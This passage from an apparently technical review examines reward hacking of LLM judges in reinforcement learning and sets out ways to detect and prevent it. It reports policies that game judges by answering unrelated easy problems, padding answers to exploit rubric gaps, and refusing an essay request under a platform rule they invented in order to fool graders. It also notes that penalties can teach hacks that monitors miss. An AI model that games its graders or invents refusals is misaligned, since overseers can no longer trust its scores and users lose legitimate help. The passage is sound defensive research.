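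Averaged over five benchmarks, the smaller model's chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts was 52.9% with NOPO and 48.9% with GRPO. For the larger model, it was 52.1% and 48.3%. Nearly all the gain came from programming and logic, where unit tests or fixed constraints rejected attempts. On the Olympiad problems, where a language model rejected them, NOPO was 0.9 points better for one model and 0.5 points worse for the other. This measure also favours methods that keep solutions varied, so these figures don't show that a single answer became more reliable.

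A judge of reasoning may be similarly one-sided. In PAPO's sample, nearly all the correct answers that the judge marked down had a fault. That supports letting a judge withhold reward, but nobody has tested NOPO with a judge that checks the reasoning behind correct answers.

### A procedure for settling disagreements

1. **Log both rates.** Record the share of passing answers that the judge fails and the share of failing answers that it passes, by problem and by checkpoint. If training sends only correct answers to the judge, send it a small random sample of failures as well. Store the extracted answer, the reference and the line that the judge quoted.
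2. **Rerun the answer check.** *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls a response an exploit candidate if the verifier in use accepts it and a stricter one rejects it. These cases deserve attention first, because the policy may learn to produce more of them. For rejections, a small model can look for equivalent answers. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter checker used only after a rule has rejected an answer, added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy for 6% more time per step.
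3. **Get a second opinion on a sample.** Use a program where possible, then a judge from another model family, then a person. More judges help less than their number suggests, since one study found that nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. People should therefore label some cases on which the judges agree. Fifty cases of each kind, from different problems, give the share of any one cause to within about 14 points.
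4. **Repair or remove bad problems.** Sort the disagreements by problem, since a wrong reference affects every rollout on it. Correct the reference if a person confirms the error, and remove the problem if its wording allows two answers. Don't remove a problem just because the policy keeps failing it. Repairs need checking as well. In one audit, 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.
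5. **Fix the rules before the run.** Otherwise it is tempting to settle each case in favour of whichever signal makes the results look better.

| Finding | Correctness reward | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer passes, and a second check confirms the judge's objection | 1 | Use it |
| Answer passes, and nothing confirms the objection | 1 | Leave it out |
| Answer failed, but a second check finds it equal to the reference | Change to 1 | Use it |
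| Answer is wrong, but the judge approves | 0 | Leave it out |
| Reference or tests are in doubt | Skip the problem until someone has checked it | Leave it out |

If a training step has 1,024 rollouts, half of them are correct, and the judge objects to 30% of the correct ones, confirming every objection takes about 154 second opinions. A team that can't get that many at every step can use the judge's score without confirmation if a sample of objections shows that most are deserved, and repeat the sampling as the policy changes.

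A team that can't repair the verifier may still be able to run a trusted check occasionally. Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty verifier with a perfect one. When the faulty verifier had caused a lasting plateau, using the perfect one every tenth step was enough to reduce the plateau to a delay. When it had caused collapse, they needed the perfect one every second step, and in most cases the policy kept producing the pattern that the faulty verifier rewarded.

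## Detecting gaming of the judge during training

A judge that does well in tests before training can still fail during training, because the policy keeps changing while the judge usually stays fixed. The clearest warning is that the judge's scores rise while an independent measure, such as accuracy, stays flat. Nearly all the evidence comes from runs in which the judge's score, or a similar score, was the whole reward. Adding a verifier prevents the worst failures, but the remaining gaming is harder to notice because it occurs in solutions with the right answer.

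### A run in which the judge's score was the only reward

*PAPO* reports a run in which Qwen2.5-7B trained on the judge's score alone, even though the judge had a reference solution for every problem. Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% by step 300, which looked like ordinary progress, but then stalled while responses grew much longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, as the judge's score reached its maximum of 1. Responses eventually averaged about 6,500 tokens. Accuracy had already fallen by a third from its peak before the final crash, so regular accuracy checks would have given a team time to stop the run.

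The researchers then read some of the collapsed policy's outputs. One problem asks for every positive integer n such that n² + 1 divides n! + 1, and the answer is n = 1. In all three attempts, the policy worked on this problem for 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, then switched to the same unrelated exercise about two perpendicular vectors, solved it neatly and gave the answer 2. A policy trained on the verifier alone solved the original problem in all three attempts, using about half as many tokens. The collapsed policy seems to have learned that a tidy solution to an easy problem earns a high score even when it answers a different question.

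Gaming of the judge probably grows through a feedback loop. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, and the judge gives one long response 0.5 and the others 0. GRPO's normalisation turns the 0.5 into an advantage of +2.65, so the policy writes more responses like it. When six of the eight earn 0.5, the other two get −1.73, and training pushes the policy away from its older style. Once all eight earn full marks, every advantage is zero and the reward does not push the policy back.

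A simpler fault, the judge's limited context, may have contributed. The problem, the reference solution, the response and the judge's own analysis all had to fit within 8,192 tokens, so some of the longest responses may not have fitted. A team should log any response that its judge can read only in part.

### Why a similar run didn't collapse

The Rubric Reward Model (RRM) experiment also used a judge's score as the only reward, and its policy solved more problems than one rewarded for correct final answers. There are three plausible reasons why the policy didn't collapse.

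The RRM run lasted 200 steps. PAPO's judge-only run was still improving at step 200 and would also have looked like a success if it had stopped there. The comparison is rough because a step may involve different amounts of training in the two runs. But the RRM policy's solutions had also been getting longer.

The RRM also had a rubric for each problem, while PAPO's judge applied one general standard to all of them. If a problem's rubric has criteria about divisibility, a response should get no credit for an irrelevant passage about perpendicular vectors.

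The training algorithm could also matter, because the feedback loop depends on GRPO's normalisation within each group. An algorithm without that normalisation would give a lone half mark less influence.

*PAPO* cites the RRM work but doesn't compare the two runs, so all three explanations are untested. Run length alone could explain the difference, so the RRM result isn't evidence that a detailed judge is safe in a long run. Continuing the RRM run to 1,000 steps would be the most direct test.

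### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

Detailed rubrics have failed elsewhere. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on open-ended medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They wanted to distinguish judge errors, such as crediting a criterion the response doesn't meet, from rubric gaps, such as omitting something important. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses, but its grades weren't used in training.

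To detect errors by the judge, they looked at criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 76–83% | 92% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
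| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, medical (7-point scale, no rubric) | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science (7-point scale, no rubric) | −1.65 | −0.31 |

With the weaker judge, most of the policy's apparent gains late in training came from undeserved credit. The share of new credits that are wrong can also rise when genuine gains run out. If 40 of 100 new credits are wrong at first and 30 of 50 are wrong later, the share rises from 40% to 60% even though the number of wrong credits falls. A team should therefore track that number as well.

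The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judge credited a compound criterion when the response met only part of it, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. For the tank problem, a judge might credit "finds the inflow and the leak" to a solution that finds only the inflow. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions, so splitting compound criteria should help with either judge.

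A stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's responses had become more complete (+1.07 points out of 7) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

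The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something made up 90.2% of their weight, while criteria about errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. The policy could gain by adding material and lost little when some of it was wrong. Benchmarks can have the same weakness. HealthBench scores kept rising in the strong-judge run, but 76% of that benchmark's weight also rewards including content. A rubric for mathematical reasoning that only lists required values has this flaw too, since a solution could include every correct value alongside several wrong ones. Criteria for specific mistakes, like the PITFALL items in SRaR, give the policy an incentive to leave out wrong material.

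Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled responses, and measured how probable the policy would have found those responses without the rubric:

gap = average of [log P(response without rubric) − log P(response with rubric)] / response length

If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could read the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. However, the gap can't be used to detect a flawed rubric. In the strong-judge runs, it kept moving toward zero even though judges without the rubric rated the final model below the untrained one.

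### How soon a policy finds a bias

To study when gaming begins, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge themselves. The reward was

r = q + 0.5b

where q is an ordinary rubric score and b is 1 if the response contains a planted feature, such as praise for itself. Because they recorded q separately, they could see when r began to rise without it. They dated the start of gaming to the step at which r had pulled away from q and the feature was common among high-scoring responses. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, gamed the judge in six of eight settings.

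| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Gaming began | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 | Step 75 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 | Step 86 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | Step 454 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | Step 132 |
| Following instructions | A set format | 0.86 | Step 301 | Step 383 |
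| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | Step 482 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature is associated with success. If 60% of successful responses contain it and 40% of unsuccessful ones do, the ratio is (0.6/0.4)/(0.4/0.6), or 2.25. Within each task, the policy found features with higher ratios sooner, probably because ordinary progress was already making them more common. There were only six runs, but the pattern is worrying for mathematics, where longer working and explicit checks often accompany correct solutions. A judge's bias towards these features may be among the first that a policy exploits, and the exploitation will look like progress.

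Gaming also spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after gaming began. The exception was the run with the set format, which the model produced only 66% of the time even when asked for it.

The last column of the table comes from an AI agent that read the training logs without access to q or b. It compared early and late responses, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often it occurred and narrowed down when it began. Its estimates of the starting point were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the gaming in three of the six runs, and showing one of them the scores didn't help. A trick may look harmless in a single response and become obvious only when compared with earlier ones. But all six runs contained gaming, so the comparison can't show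 the false-alarm rate, and a real judge may have several biases at once.

### Outputs that deceive other judges

Comparing the training judge with an outside judge detects gaming only if the policy hasn't learned to deceive both. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show that a policy can learn to do so. They trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, which also graded the final policies. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others learned from the larger model's reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

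Every policy trained with a judge that gave immediate scores ended up gaming it, scoring high with that judge while its scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B prevented it.

The researchers discovered the gaming by reading responses. Scores from GPT-OSS-120B had also risen for policies trained with the reasoning judges, which made those policies appear far better. Asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, a Llama policy refused and cited a platform rule against writing essays. It added a marker suggesting that its response had ended, praised the refusal as correct, and invented the text of the rule. It used this strategy consistently across about 100 responses that the researchers inspected. The trick still worked on GPT-OSS-120B after they rewrote the judge's instructions to target it.

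The trick also worked on GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model compares responses, GPT-4.1 chose this policy's responses over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. This ranked the policy, a small model that refused to write essays, above Gemini 2.5. Both judges that the trick worked on are OpenAI models, so the result is weaker evidence about judges from other companies. The two Qwen policies also didn't do as well on the benchmark.

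The failure with the reasoning judges is more dangerous for a team watching a run. A widening gap between the training judge's scores and an outside judge's scores is good evidence of gaming, but a policy can game the judge without producing one, so someone has to read the responses.

### When a penalty makes gaming worse

Nagori (2026) found in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* that penalising one trick can encourage another. Nagori trained models to answer questions from supplied documents and rewarded them using simple word-matching measures of what judges look for. The models learned to copy from the documents. In a controlled comparison with six matched random seeds, a format penalty raised the copy rate to 0.99, compared with 0.27 when the training only cleaned up the output. One possible reason is that copied passages rarely break formatting rules.

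Copying was a problem because the copied text often replaced the answer. On medical questions with known answers, models trained with Nagori's own setup averaged 21% accuracy, counting only answers they stated themselves, compared with 51% before training. A judge that checks answers only against the documents would still rate copied text as highly faithful. One such measure also returned no score for 28–41% of answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% before training, so its average covered a smaller share of the answers.

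Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model hacks that the monitor can't detect. Their alternative directs the updates from flagged responses into a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In their experiments, this also prevented hacks that the monitor had missed, but they used only small models and simple monitors.

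### What changes when the reward includes a verifier

| Experiment | Reward | Verifier in the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| *PAPO*, judge-only run | Judge with a general rubric | No, but the researchers tracked accuracy |
| RRM run | Judge with a rubric for each problem | No, but the researchers tracked accuracy |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Judge with a rubric for each question | No, the questions are open-ended |
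| Wang and colleagues | Judge plus a planted bias | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Trained judge | No |
| Nagori | Word-matching measures | No, but some questions had known answers |
| *PAPO*, full method | Verifier, plus the judge among correct answers | Yes |

Only the last run resembles how a team would add a judge to RLVR, and it didn't collapse. If the judge can't reward wrong answers, the perpendicular vectors and the invented platform rule would earn nothing, because a verifier would give them no credit.

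The policy can still game the judge among correct answers. If the judge slightly favours longer solutions, normalisation enlarges that preference. Accuracy can't reliably detect this gaming, because it may stay flat whether the judge's score is rising because the reasoning is sounder or because the policy has learned to sound more thorough. Distinguishing the two requires a measure of soundness that doesn't come from the judge.

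### Warning signs and responses

A team should record the judge's raw scores, since normalised advantages average zero by design and show no trend.

| Signal | How to tell gaming from progress | Response if it is gaming |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's score rises while accuracy is flat | People grade correct solutions from an early and a late checkpoint without knowing which is which | Return to a checkpoint from before the rise and correct the judge or rubric |
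| Solutions get longer | Shorten some without removing needed steps, and see whether the judge's score falls | Reward necessary steps only, and test the change in a short run |
| Self-checks and claims of correctness multiply | Delete them and score the solution again | Require the judge to quote the working that meets each criterion |
| The gap to an outside judge widens | Find the criteria on which the two judges disagree | Split or reword those criteria, or replace the judge |
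| Whole groups of correct answers get full marks | People look for flaws that the judge has missed | Make the rubric stricter, or stop using the judge |
| The judge returns no score more often | Read the responses that it failed to score | Repair the judge's input, and don't leave these cases out of the average |

For the first signal, returning to an earlier checkpoint is safer than adding a penalty and continuing to train, because the policy has already learned the trick and may learn to hide it.

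When responses get longer during training, a correlation between length and score isn't enough to show that the policy is gaming the judge. Before training, *PAPO*'s judge showed no obvious length bias, scoring even the longest quarter of correct responses only 0.02 higher than people did. But those responses averaged 1,508 tokens and the final policy wrote about 4,600, so the test can't show how the judge treats text three times as long. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a case study of a policy that learned to add headings and "key context" sections it invented, describes a test for formatting bias in which a language model reformats existing responses without changing their content and the judge scores them again.

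Self-checking is an ambiguous sign of gaming because real checks are useful. Self-correction phrases also became much more common in SRaR's runs. A useful check shows work that could expose an error, such as "60 + 120 = 180, so the amounts agree", rather than just claiming that "this solution is fully verified". *OPD Before RL* (2026) shows how much credit such claims can earn. It used keyword matching to find responses that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, then had a 32-billion-parameter model regrade them criterion by criterion. Their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. After 600 steps of another run the paper describes, all eight responses earned full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric could no longer rank those responses.

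How the gap between the training judge's scores and an outside judge's changes during training matters more than its size, because one judge may simply be stricter. Suppose the training judge's average score rises from 0.70 to 0.90 while the outside judge's rises from 0.62 to 0.64. Only a tenth of the improvement appears in the outside judge's scores. With 200 solutions per checkpoint and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the score differences between the judges, each estimate of the gap has a margin of error of about 0.04.

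These checks need to be frequent, since *PAPO*'s final crash took 100 steps and the planted biases spread about as quickly. Checking 200 solutions every 25 steps would take 8,000 outside grades over a 1,000-step run. That is less than 1% of the rollouts if each step has 1,024. At each check, the team should also read about 20 of the highest-scoring responses and compare them with responses from the start of training.

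### The final evaluation

The final evaluation should use graders that had no part in training, writing the rubrics or choosing the checkpoint. The cheapest option is a judge from another model family. It should grade each solution twice, once with the training rubric and once with only an instruction to find errors. If it scores the new policy higher with the rubric but the old policy higher without it, the rubric probably has a gap like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found.

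People should then grade a sample of solutions from both policies, because judges from different families can share a weakness. The graders should see the solutions in random order, without the judge's scores or the policies' names. *PAPO*'s annotators also worked without this information, but they graded only responses from before training, so a team should repeat the grading on the final policy's solutions.

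Comparing two policies by the share of their correct answers that have unsound reasoning takes many grades. If the true shares are 38% and 33%, about the difference in the RRM experiment, estimating that difference with a margin of error of 5 points requires about 700 correct solutions from each policy, even if every solution comes from a different problem. The policies may also solve different problems. A policy that solves more problems probably solves harder ones, where sound reasoning is more difficult, and this alone can make its share look worse. The team should therefore compare the policies on problems that both solve, and separately report how many problems each solves with sound reasoning.

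For a fair comparison, the policy trained with the verifier alone should also get the computation that the other run uses for judging. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, judging took about 43% of the time in each step, so a run without it could have completed about 1.75 times as many steps in the same time. Extra steps may not help a policy that has stopped improving, so the team should also try using the time for more rollouts per problem or for harder problems.

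Length needs a similar adjustment. If the new policy writes 4,500 tokens per problem and the old one 1,500, the old one can make three attempts in the same number of tokens and submit the most common answer. A second comparison can cap both policies at the same number of tokens. If the new policy's accuracy advantage disappears in these comparisons, training with the judge has mainly made it write more. The extra length may still be worthwhile if the human graders find the reasoning sounder.
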